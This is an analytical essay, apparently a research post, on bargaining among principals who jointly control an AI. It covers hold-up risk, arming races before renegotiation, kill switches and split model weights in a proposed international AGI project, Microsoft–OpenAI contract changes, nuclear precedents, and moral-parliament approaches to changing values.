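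B's decision also depends on how long the original terms will last. With a discount factor of 0.9, its own programme is worth 200. If the original terms give B 50 for one period and it gets 15 per period after that, the total is worth 185, so B refuses. If they last two periods, the total rises to about 217, and B accepts even though it expects A to force worse terms on it later.

A party that fears hold-up may also commit less to the joint project. Klein and colleagues expect such parties to pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want, and to avoid investments that tie them to one partner. For example, B might keep its best engineers at home or refuse to rebuild its hospitals' software around the shared AI. These precautions make the joint project less productive even if A never intended to reopen the terms.

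### Evidence from trade

States seem to fear hold-up in practice. In *States Held Hostage*, Carnegie (2014) studies cases in which a state avoids a productive investment because it would give another state more power to extract political concessions. For instance, a country might hesitate to build factories that serve one foreign market if that market's government could then make demands about its foreign policy. Carnegie finds that membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) increases trade most between politically dissimilar states, which have the most to fear from each other. Membership also increases fixed investment and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts.

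This is what we would expect if the WTO's rules made hold-up harder, but the evidence is indirect. A country that has closed its AI programme may also have nowhere else to buy what it needs, whereas a country that loses an export market can usually look for another.

Outside enforcement also has limits. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* (2015), Carnegie argues that international institutions displace coercion into other policy areas. If A couldn't change B's share of the AI, it might put pressure on B over defence or visas instead. A strong member can also disable the enforcer. According to Pelc (2024), a US move against the judges of the WTO's appeals body has left that body inoperative since late 2019. Other members have built a substitute, and Pelc finds growing evidence that it deters trade restrictions among them. Such a substitute needs several members who still want rules, so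 it wouldn't help B in a project with only two principals.

### Two nuclear bargains

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards. Other countries would give up any bomb programme and accept inspections. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the controls were working. No country could veto its own punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before the controls began. The two sides never agreed, so neither gave up or received anything, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

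Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have been in B's position, closing its programme while its rival still had bombs. Even after disposing of them, the United States would have known how to make more. To reduce one such danger, the American report Baruch drew on had proposed spreading the authority's plants among countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its own territory. Hold-up was probably only part of the reason the plan failed, because Stalin wanted a bomb anyway and did not want foreign inspectors in his country.

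When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, and by mid-1996 it had sent all of them to Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it, but none of them promised to defend it. The United States also helped with the dismantling, and Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

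The fuel and the warheads moved in stages during the same period, so each side could stop if the other did. The promise about borders had to last for decades after Ukraine sent away its last warhead, when it had nothing left to withhold. But Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up less than one would infer from the number of warheads. Russia also wasn't trying to get better terms for the nuclear deal when it attacked. The case is better evidence about the value of unenforced assurances than about hold-up in the strict sense.

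### OpenAI and Microsoft

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI came closer to the example of A and B, although their contract concerns access and money, not an AI's target. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the earlier deal barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research or training models above a certain size. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, called this "a big limitation" for a company of its scale. The Decoder reports that the ban on developing AGI was to last until 2030.

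OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which might have let it end or change Microsoft's rights. Fortune (2025) had reported in October that people saw this as possible leverage and that Microsoft was worried about a premature announcement. Microsoft had leverage too, because OpenAI wanted Microsoft's approval for a corporate restructuring. The Decoder adds that OpenAI wanted to reduce the 20 percent share of its revenue that it paid Microsoft, while Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its access beyond 2030.

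The two companies have changed the terms twice since then, in agreements that OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) summarise.

| | Before | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred | Allowed, alone or with others | No change announced |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Reportedly to 2030 | To 2032, including models after AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
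| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20 percent of revenue | Until an expert panel confirms AGI | Until 2030 whatever the technology does, with a cap |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud provider | Microsoft had first refusal | No first refusal, but OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Microsoft's services | Any provider, though products usually launch on Microsoft's cloud first |

Two of these changes deal directly with hold-up. Microsoft regained the right to build its own AGI, and OpenAI lost its sole power to decide when AGI had arrived. The April amendment went further by tying payments to a date instead of a disputed event. OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, giving it something like the press owner's second customer.

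Microsoft had frontier models of its own by June 2026, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). The partnership survived, and *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September at $10 billion, about 11 percent of its total. A right to rebuild can therefore coexist with a valuable joint project. But Microsoft was an unusually strong B, because it already had an AI unit and plenty of data centres, and it could have gone to court. A mid-sized country that had closed its only serious laboratory would take much longer to recover.

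### An international AGI project

Philosopher William MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, written for Forethought, would require several countries to make B's sacrifice at once by agreeing not to train frontier models outside the project. But the draft treaty allows outside training runs above 10^27 calculations if the project approves them and can check that the models will not be able to automate much AI research. A member could therefore keep some AI industry, but not the kind of system it would need to catch up with the project if it left.

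The plan also aims to give the project at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, which would leave no rival project for a dissatisfied member to join. A member that left and resumed frontier training without permission would lose its "good standing" and all AI-related trade. One that left without doing so might still get cheap access to some models and a small amount of equity, but the remaining members would vote on whether it deserved them. A member's fallback would therefore depend largely on the partners it was bargaining with.

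The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and decide most questions alone. Constraints on the AI's target, releases of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and changes to the treaty would need two-thirds of the votes. In the main proposal, these decisions would also need the consent of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others.

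The draft treaty leaves out that second requirement. Companies can buy some of the 23 percent of equity set aside for later investors, but they get no votes. If they bought 22 of those 23 percentage points and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 votes out of 78, exactly two-thirds, and could change the target without anyone else's consent.

Even the stronger version of the rule does not cover everything a host could use for hold-up. For example, the draft's list of major decisions does not include how to divide computing time, so the United States could slow its partners' work and blame maintenance, much like the owner of the press. Enforcement is on the list, but acting against a member that breaks the rules takes two-thirds of the votes, and the draft does not stop that member from voting. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could block any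 action against itself, which is the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

The physical safeguards are more useful because they limit what the host could gain by acting alone. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If such measures reduced A's fallback from 70 to 20, a fresh bargain would give B 40 instead of 15, even though B still had no programme of its own. However, if any founder can use the switches alone, New Zealand could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the United States.

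These protections weaken if one member gets far ahead of the others. A kill switch protects B only while A needs the machines that the switch controls. If A's researchers learn enough from the project to build a successor in secret, the switches and split weights no longer protect B. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that very fast progress turns the first AGI project into a de facto world government. In that case, who really controls the project would matter more than its voting rules. Other countries might still restrain a leader by withholding parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, which makes essential chip-making machines, would keep that leverage even if it closed all its AI laboratories, but Canada would have nothing comparable.

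The treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought argues that people will design better institutions after more time to think and with advanced AI to help. But the members would be negotiating after years without independent programmes, when their alternatives to a deal might be weakest.

The risk varies widely among members. New Zealand gives up almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models, and Forethought argues that countries outside a US project might have no influence at all. China would give up far more, but the plan invites it to join only as a non-founder, without a kill switch or part of the weights. The strongest protections would therefore go mostly to countries with little to lose, while China, which has the most reason to fear hold-up, would have to rely on votes.

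### Ways to protect the party that closes

In the earlier case, A could get 70 from running the shared AI alone and B would have nothing. The table shows how much of each remedy B would then need to do better by joining than by staying out. The figures are based on A reopening the terms at once, except with payment in advance, where A waits until the second period.

| Remedy | What B would need |
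|---|---|
| Shared control | A could get less than 60 by running the AI alone |
| Payment in advance | B receives more than 65 of the 100 points in the first period |
| Deposit | A forfeits more than 50 points to B if it breaks away |
| Right to rebuild | B could return to 20 per period within six periods, at no cost |
| Dormant capability | B keeps a fallback of more than 10 per period, with no upkeep |

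Shared control addresses the source of A's advantage. Klein and colleagues favour common ownership when assets depend heavily on each other, and companies can achieve it by merging. They also quote the economist Frank Knight on the need to protect a corporation's members from one another. For states, legal ownership of a data centre probably matters less than whose soldiers can enter it.

Paying B in advance can make the deal worthwhile for B, but it does not stop A from reopening the terms. B would still end up with 15 per period and would have to make the advance payment last. A also needs protection, because B might take the money and keep its laboratory. A third party could hold the payment until inspectors confirmed that the laboratory had closed.

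A deposit is an exit penalty that A sets aside in advance and B receives if A leaves. A deposit of 350 points, three and a half times the project's output in one period, would cancel everything A could gain by reopening the terms, so the split would stay at 50/50. If nobody received the money, A would have to risk twice as much, because B's fallback would remain at zero. A deposit that seemed large at the founding could also stop deterring a principal that had since become very rich, or strong enough to take the money back.

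To use a right to rebuild, B would need access to chips and trained people, and probably a current copy of the project's research. The estimate of six periods also assumes that B's new programme would be as valuable as its old one. If the shared AI improved quickly in the meantime, B might spend six years building something that nobody wanted.

Keeping the old programme dormant avoids that delay but costs money every year. If B could restart it immediately, a fresh bargain would give B 25, so B would join only if upkeep cost less than 5 per period. Some of this spending could be useful anyway, since a second team could check the shared AI or take over if it failed. But A may reasonably worry that B is also keeping the team as a threat.

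B can combine several of these remedies by closing its programme in stages. It could shut a quarter, wait until the shared controls had removed a quarter of what A could get by running the AI alone, and then repeat the process. If A reopened the terms right after B's first closure, A's and B's fallbacks would be 70 and 15, and B would get 22.5. Halfway through, the fallbacks would be 35 and 10, and B would get 37.5. B would never get less than the 20 it had at the start, even if A broke its promise at the worst moment. If B closed everything first, it would be back at 15. Closing in stages works only if inspectors can measure A's control over the system and reduce it gradually, which would be hard if a single copy of the weights were enough to run it.

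## Building threats before the terms are reopened

A dormant AI programme protects B from hold-up, but it also gives B leverage when the terms are reviewed. A could keep one for the same reasons. If both know the review date, each has time to improve its own fallback or damage the other's, and these preparations cost money even if nobody uses them.

### The arming game

Suppose A and B agreed at the founding that they would renegotiate on a fixed date and that the old terms would lapse if the talks failed. The new terms will last for one period. Each has a fallback of 20, and before the talks either can spend 5 on a reserve programme that raises its fallback to 40. Under Nash's rule, each extra point of fallback adds half a point to its owner's share, so the programme adds 10 points. The table shows what A and B end up with after subtracting what they spent on the programme.

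| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | 50, 50 | 40, 55 |
| A builds | 55, 40 | 45, 45 |

A does better by building whether or not B builds, and the same is true of B. So both build, the split stays at 50/50, and each is 5 points worse off than if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side is greedy or mistaken.

The race can continue, because each principal has a reason to keep spending as long as one more point of spending adds more than two points to its fallback. After both have built once, the surplus has dropped from 60 to 20. If both fallbacks rose above 50, A and B would have no reason to share an AI.

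Repeated talks can discourage A and B from building threats if they negotiate every period and each can see what the other spent last time. A gains 5 by building when B does not, but if B responds by building before every later review, A then loses 5 per period, a loss with a present value of 45 at a discount factor of 0.9. If there is only a single review, ten years away, B cannot retaliate in this way.

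### Choosing what to threaten

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to parties who choose their own fallbacks. Each declares what it will do if the talks fail, and they then divide the gains from that starting point. He assumed that both would have to carry out their threats.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) explain in *Cooperative Strategic Games* that when the parties can pay each other, each picks the threat that would leave it furthest ahead of the other, or least far behind. The parties then split the largest total they can produce so that the same gap remains between them. A party may therefore threaten something that would hurt itself, provided it hurts the other side more. If A could damage both principals' programmes, leaving itself with a fallback of 15 and B with 5, A would get 55 points, even though its own fallback had become worse.

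With only two principals, a threat that would hurt both equally gives neither an advantage. In a larger group, a principal that shuts down the shared AI loses one share while the others together lose several, so threatening to do it can give that principal an advantage. Suppose four principals would normally get 25 points each, all would get nothing without the AI, and only one can switch it off. By Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, that principal gets 37.5 points and the others get about 21 each. A penalty of 50 points for using the switch would remove the advantage. So would giving everyone a switch, because their positions would then be identical.

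Kohlberg and Neyman also analyze very large groups, using the example of a regulator whose approval everyone needs. A single regulator's position is worth a quarter of the total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are worth 42 percent combined, but if either can approve alone, they are worth only about 8 percent combined. For a shared AI, this is a strong argument for requiring two principals to agree before anyone can shut it down, but one of them might refuse in a real emergency.

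These figures assume that everyone believes the threats. The other principals might doubt that a partner dependent on the shared AI would switch it off, unless the partner had handed the decision to software it could not override.

### Rules that reward threats less

How much the parties arm also depends on how they expect to divide the benefits. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two sides that claim the same land. Each divides its resources between guns, which improve its chance of winning a fight, and labour, which produces goods. Both would rather share the land than fight over it, because each extra piece is worth less than the last, so they use the guns only to influence the division.

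They compare three rules. "Split the surplus" gives both sides the same gain over their fallbacks. "Equal sacrifice" makes both sides give up the same amount from the most each could get while leaving the other its fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. If the sides are identical, each gets half the land under any of these rules, so the best rule for both is the one that leads them to buy the fewest guns. They buy the fewest under equal sacrifice, more under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the most under split the surplus.

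This is because the rules give fallbacks different amounts of influence. Under the split-the-surplus rule, buying guns directly increases the buyer's claim, while both sides share the loss from a smaller surplus. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, buying guns lowers the most the buyer could get, which weakens its claim. Guns help the buyer only indirectly, by lowering the most the other side could get.

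The effect is easy to calculate if A and B each value a share at its square root, so that a share four times as large is worth twice as much. On this assumption, the table shows A's share after A alone raises its fallback from 20 points to 40.

| Rule | A's share |
|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 63.0 |
| Nash | 60.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 60.5 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58.4 |

If a reserve programme cost the equivalent of 10 points of share, both principals would build it under every rule except equal sacrifice. Nash's rule gives results very close to Kalai–Smorodinsky here, as it did in simulations by Anbarci and colleagues, who could not rank it mathematically. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds that when the gains from trade are large, at least one of the split-the-surplus and equal-sacrifice rules can lead to no arming, whereas Nash's rule always leads to some.

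If A and B each value every point equally, as they do in the arming game, all four rules give the same 60/40 split. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, report that the main theories of bargaining with chosen threats similarly coincide when two parties can pay each other freely. Equal sacrifice is therefore more promising for disputes over things that principals cannot easily trade, or for principals who care much more about their first points than their last.

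The ranking is also less clear for unequal parties. Anbarci and colleagues found in simulations that when the two sides differ substantially, there may be no rule that is best for both. A more practical problem is that the model assumes the sides will keep to the rule they expected. Once A has built its programme, it would gain by insisting on the split-the-surplus rule, so B would need some way to hold A to the original one.

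### Paying a rival not to build

Suppose only A can build a reserve programme. If A builds it, A expects 60 points minus the 5 it uses to build, and B expects 40. If B offers a 57/43 split on condition that A does not build, both do better, because they share the 5 points A would have used. A has no reason to accept the offer and build anyway, since building would leave it with 55.

The political scientist William Spaniel developed this idea for nuclear weapons in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019). In his account, a state will not build weapons if its rival can credibly threaten a preventive war, or if they cost too much to be worthwhile. Otherwise, the rival offers concessions that reflect the value of the weapons, and the state accepts. The deal lasts because the state would start building if the concessions stopped.

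Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) points out that if building weapons is too cheap, the rival saves little by paying and may prefer to attack. A state in this position therefore benefits from a cost low enough to make its threat believable and high enough to make a deal worthwhile. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the abstract of a talk by Spaniel, says that efforts to make nuclear weapons more expensive often leave both sides better off.

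The same abstract describes two ways such deals can fail. If the state expects to lose its ability to build, it also expects the payments to stop once that happens, so it may build while it can. The rival may also offer too little if it is unsure whether the state can build or has already begun.

Spaniel's *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (2015) uses a closing window of this kind to explain why the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons in 1949. The United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to launch another war immediately, but Moscow worried that it might do so later. New export controls could have a similar effect on a shared AI's principals. A principal that expects to lose access to advanced chips next year has a reason to start its own programme now, even if its partners offer good terms.

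*Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019) says that more than five times as many states could have developed nuclear weapons as have done so, and attributes the difference to agreements. This is suggestive, but the count doesn't separate states that agreements stopped from states that never wanted the weapons. A Duck of Minerva writer finds the theory persuasive but doesn't claim that such deals are the main reason so few states have nuclear weapons.

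Payments between A and B could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. If B pays A not to build its programme, other principals may hire research teams mainly to be paid to disband them. And if both A and B can build, equal payments cancel out, so they are back in the arming game and need some other reason to trust each other's restraint.

### Telling threats from insurance

For a jointly controlled AI, threat capacity means anything a principal could use to win better terms by improving its own fallback or worsening another's. Much of it also has legitimate uses. One way to judge whether a principal wants it for bargaining is to ask if the principal would still want it were the terms never to be reopened.

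A reserve AI programme passes this test if it is just a small team that checks the shared system and could take over from it. A team large enough to train a rival model and due to be ready in the month of the review would be harder to justify.

Stockpiled chips protect a principal against a blockade or a factory fire. But chips lose value as better ones appear, so a principal that wanted only that protection would replace its stock steadily. A huge purchase just before the talks looks more like preparation for bargaining.

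A supply bottleneck is different because the principal that controls it usually controlled it before the project began. The Netherlands did not develop its chip-making machines to threaten its partners in a future AI project, and it could reasonably keep that industry as protection against being cheated. But it would be using the bottleneck as a threat if it made deliveries depend on how the talks went or tried to stop its partners from finding another supplier.

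The ability to disable the shared system is the most awkward case, because somebody must be able to stop an AI that malfunctions. An off switch that the principals openly agree to is legitimate, even though it gives its holders some leverage. A secret back door is much harder to defend, because the principal that installed it could have asked for a switch.

### Making preparation less worthwhile

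Principals could agree to ignore threats built since the last agreement. A would then gain nothing from its reserve programme in the arming game. But like a frozen baseline, this rule discourages only small build-ups, because A could still gain by building enough to make leaving worthwhile.

Inspections would expose secret growth and reduce the uncertainty that can ruin a deal like Spaniel's. However, inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are for. They may also learn where B keeps its reserve systems and how to disable them, which would help a partner choose a threat.

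A cap on how far the terms can move at one review is simpler to enforce. If shares can change by at most 3 points, A would spend 5 to gain 3, so it would not build a reserve programme for one review alone. But a programme that lasts could move the split to 53/47, then 56/44, and reach 60/40 at the fourth review, so the cap works best against threats that are expensive to maintain. It can also prevent a change the project needs. If A's fallback has risen to 60 for reasons unrelated to the talks, a move from 50 to 53 will not persuade it to stay.

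Uncertain review dates make it harder to prepare at the last minute. Suppose reviews happen every ten periods, and a better fallback on the day of the talks gains A 10 points per period until the next review. If the date is fixed, A needs its reserve programme ready for only one period in ten, and being ready in that period is worth up to 100 points to A (ignoring discounting). If each period instead has a one-in-ten chance of a review, A has to be ready all the time, and being ready is worth at most 10 points per period.

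Surprise reviews would deter an expensive threat, such as renting a vast number of chips for a month. But if readiness costs only 5 per period, both principals will still pay for it, and they will do so in every period instead of one in ten. Surprise reviews can therefore increase the waste they were meant to reduce. They also do nothing about lasting advantages, such as what a research team has learned.

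### Limiting the damage from a clash

If both principals bring strong threats to the talks and neither gives way, they may have to carry out those threats. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to limit the damage. These change how the parties' representatives behave so that everyone is at least as well off as they would have been without the change, however the dispute would have turned out.

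*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both sides would then avoid the damage of fighting.

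*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on promises people can check afterwards, so that courts or concern for reputation could enforce them. In one example, the players replace part of their dispute with a "token" version, in which an outcome that was worth *v* is worth 0.6*v* + 2. This improves every payoff below 5. Because the change preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the differences between them, the players can be expected to make the same choices as before.

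DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. In their main example, two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting for their principals.

| | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give in, so no meeting happens. A renegotiation program adds a step to prevent this. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies. If they would clash, and the other program would renegotiate to the same better outcome, both switch to it. Here they could switch to slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

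DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, by its own estimate, a player loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, as long as it is certain that the other side will not punish this willingness. This means that when the two programs fail to agree on a better outcome, the other side's program must treat the player's program exactly as it would have treated the player's original strategy.

The players could still disagree about which better outcome to switch to. In a more flexible version, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program's set, and both take an efficient outcome from the overlap. If the players are also sure that nobody will punish them for adding certain outcomes to their sets, each can expect at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in the meeting example. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this guarantee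 cannot be improved in general, because players may still fail to agree on anything better.

The value of such a guarantee to A and B depends on how destructive a clash would be. If they consider only splits that leave each with at least its fallback of 20, the least either can get from an efficient split is 20, which they could also get by separating peacefully. But if they had threatened to sabotage each other's programmes, and carrying out the threats would leave each with 5, the guarantee would save each of them 15.

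However, the theory assumes that the programs can read each other's code precisely and that both sides know all the payoffs, and rival governments might not allow that much openness. It also treats each player's expectations about the other as fixed, but these could change once a clash became less damaging. In the meeting example, principal 2 gets 1 by giving in and accepting slot 1. Insisting on slot 2 might leave it with 0 if there is no renegotiation, but renegotiation guarantees it at least 1, so it has no reason to give in. If both principals reason this way, they get 1 each, although either one's favourite slot would have given them a total of 4.

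The sides also keep competing over shares, because the improved outcome depends on what would have happened without it. In the lottery over territory, a side that buys more weapons beforehand still gets better odds.

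## When principals' values change

A principal may also want new terms because it now wants the shared AI to do something different, even if it hasn't grown stronger or built a threat. Suppose A and B split the AI's output 50/50, and A decides to use its half for hospitals instead of spacecraft. B loses nothing, and the AI can follow A's new instructions. The change matters to B only if it concerns something they cannot divide.

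Suppose A and B disagree about how cautious the AI should be. On a scale from 0 to 100, A wants 30 and B wants 70, and they have agreed to split the difference, which gives 50. If A comes to want 10, the same formula gives 40, ten points further from what B wants. But A has no more say than before, because both preferences still have equal weight.

### The moral parliament

In one well-known model of moral disagreement, a change of opinion does change how much each side counts. The model began as advice for one person unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates trade support on one issue for support on another, then vote. Someone who is 90 percent confident in egoism and 10 percent in utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly. They might still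 give some income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to secure that funding.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a diner who divides her confidence among four views about eating animals. The view she finds most likely, at 40 percent, favours pork pie. A parliament of delegates representing these views would probably choose lentil curry, because it is the only dish that no delegate strongly objects to.

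Both versions of the model protect small groups by giving the delegates a false belief. The delegates think that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a tenth of the delegates, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates never find this out, but real principals would notice after a few votes.

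The more important difference is what the seats stand for. Inside one head they measure confidence, which has to add up to 100 percent, so a person who becomes surer of one view must become less sure of the others. Between principals, the seats come from the bargain. If A converts from one view to another, A's delegates get new instructions and B keeps all its seats. A's new opinion may be a reason for B to listen, if A has found a good argument, but it is no evidence that B should have less say. (Weights that follow predictive success, as in Critch's rule, are no exception, because they respond to beliefs about facts.)

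The two kinds of parliament can be combined. Suppose A and B have 50 seats each, and A is 60 percent confident in view X and 40 percent in view Y, so it gives X 30 of its seats and Y 20. If A's confidence moves to 90/10, X gets 45 of A's seats and Y gets 5, while B still has 50.

### A trade between two views

Trades are harder to handle when confidence changes after one side has done its part. Suppose X prioritizes people alive today, Y prioritizes later generations, and A has to decide how to use its half of the shared AI's time. Directing all of that time this year is worth 10 to X and 2 to Y, each in its own units. Next year, when A has to make some long-lasting decisions about energy, directing all of it is worth 4 to X and 10 to Y. Directing only part of the time is worth proportionally less.

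With A's confidence at 60/40, X could direct 60 percent of the time in both years and get 8.4, while Y would get 4.8. If X instead directs everything this year and Y directs everything next year, each gets 10. They agree, and X takes its turn. Over the winter, A reads and argues about ethics, and its confidence moves to 90/10, which raises the question of whether Y still gets its year.

The case for honouring the trade is that Y's delegates have already given up 40 percent of this year's time, which X has used. If such trades lapsed whenever confidence changed, delegates who feared losing seats would refuse to wait for their turn, and A would lose the benefit of trading.

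The case for dropping the trade is that nobody would be cheated, because X and Y are ways of describing A's uncertainty, not people. If A keeps the trade, it will spend a year acting on a view it now gives a 10 percent chance of being right.

A property-rights approach to moral uncertainty gives an intermediate answer. Each view owns a share of A's resources in proportion to A's confidence in it, and the views can make contracts with each other. When A's confidence changes, A works out what the views would have agreed if A had always had its new levels of confidence. At 90/10, X would have refused the original trade, since simply splitting both years 90/10 would give X 12.6. But X would still have gained by directing all of this year's time and giving Y up to 35 percent of next year's, and Y would have accepted anything above 12 percent. The midpoint of that range is about 24 percent.

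Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, adapt Nash's rule instead. They raise each view's gain to the power of the person's confidence in it and maximise the product. The rule needs a fallback for each view, but there is no fact about what would happen if bargaining between one person's views failed, so they look for a fallback that makes the theory give satisfactory answers. One candidate is the worst available outcome for each view, which here means directing nothing in either year. With that fallback and confidence of 60/40, the rule selects exactly the trade that X and Y made. At 90/10, the result depends on whether the bargaining covers both years or only the one that remains.

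| How A settles next year's use of its time | Y's part |
|---|---|
| Honour the original trade | 100% |
| Nash's rule over both years, as if confidence had always been 90/10 | 35% |
| Property-rights approach, as if confidence had always been 90/10 | About 24% |
| Nash's rule over next year alone | 10% |

For a single mind, the two middle answers seem best. Giving Y all it was promised ignores A's discovery that it gave Y too many seats. A fresh bargain over next year alone ignores that Y gave up even its 10 percent of this year. The choice between the middle answers is less important, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure about the bargaining approach. They tentatively judged it worse than at least one way of averaging the theories' verdicts, weighted by confidence, but the later version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls the comparison an open question in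 its abstract.

Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy describes an idea that looks more favourable to Y. He treats worldviews as agents dividing a budget and proposes "fairness agreements", under which the grantmaker honours deals that the worldviews never made but would have made when they knew less. For instance, a worldview focused on the long-term future and one focused on the near term might have agreed that the first would get more money if the risk of civilisational collapse proved high, and less if it proved low.

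However, that deal depends on facts about the world, whereas A's confidence in the views themselves changed. Karnofsky suggests setting a worldview's budget partly by the chance that one would endorse it after extensive reflection. If A's winter of reading improved its estimate of that chance, Y's claim is now weaker. Karnofsky also says his team is unsure how to identify such agreements in practice.

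When news arrives, the property-rights approach has us imagine that the parties already had today's knowledge, while fairness agreements have us imagine that they had less. Reopening deals in light of today's knowledge may suit a single mind, but it would rule out any insurance between two principals, A and B. So if A and B had agreed to take year-long turns, B would be entitled to its whole year, however strong A's convictions had since become.

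A state falls in between. X and Y might be parties in A's coalition government, and an election might shift their split from 60/40 to 90/10. Real people made Party Y a promise, but the voters have also changed their minds. A's own institutions should settle this, and B has no stake in the answer as long as A's total share stays at half.

Newberry and Ord leave open when a moral parliament should repeal its earlier decisions. They consider a single sitting that settles every choice in a person's life, which would allow the most trades. But nobody could think through all those choices at once, and the person would be bound by the confidence they had in each moral theory that day, even if it later changed.

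### Plans that change when nobody does

A group may want to revise its plan even if no member's values or weight have changed. Suppose the shared AI can finish a medicine that gives A and B a benefit of 10 each in year 2, or a better one that gives them 14 each in year 3. A is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, and B is patient, with a factor of 0.9. A always prefers the first medicine, because a benefit of 14 a year later is worth 7 to A. B always prefers the second, because the same benefit is worth 12.6 to B. They agree to choose whichever medicine has the higher average value.

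| When and how they judge | 10 in year 2 | 14 in year 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In year 0, with equal weights | 5.3 | 6.0 | Wait |
| In year 2, with equal weights again | 10 | 9.8 | Take the 10 |
| In year 2, with the original weights carried forward | 10 | 11.3 | Wait |

In year 0, both medicines are so far off that A hardly cares which one they choose. Getting its way is worth 0.75 to A and about 2.1 to B, so they choose the medicine B prefers. By year 2, getting its way is worth 3 to A and 2.6 to B, so they choose the one A prefers.

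Jackson and Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) that this is a general problem. If members discount the future at different rates, any way of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences and does not follow just one member must be time-inconsistent. Voting does not solve the problem either. According to the abstract of the published version (2015), voting methods without a dictator lead to intransitive decisions, so a group can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose for groups with mixed discount factors. Three quarters of them showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent.

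Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem assumes the group evaluates its future in the same way at every date. The reversal disappears if the group carries its original weights forward, multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year and rescaling the weights to total 100 percent. Over two years, A's discount factor compounds to 0.25 and B's to 0.81, so weights of 50/50 become about 24/76, and the group still prefers to wait. They also point out that the laboratory subjects made one-off choices and never had to reconsider a plan later. The experiment therefore can't show that people would abandon their plans.

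This consistency reduces A's weight to about 5 percent by year 5 and to less than 0.3 percent by year 10. Whether that is fair depends on what A received earlier. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. If a planner returned ten years later and again gave the twins equal weight, Ada would get some of Bertha's savings. Most people would think this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

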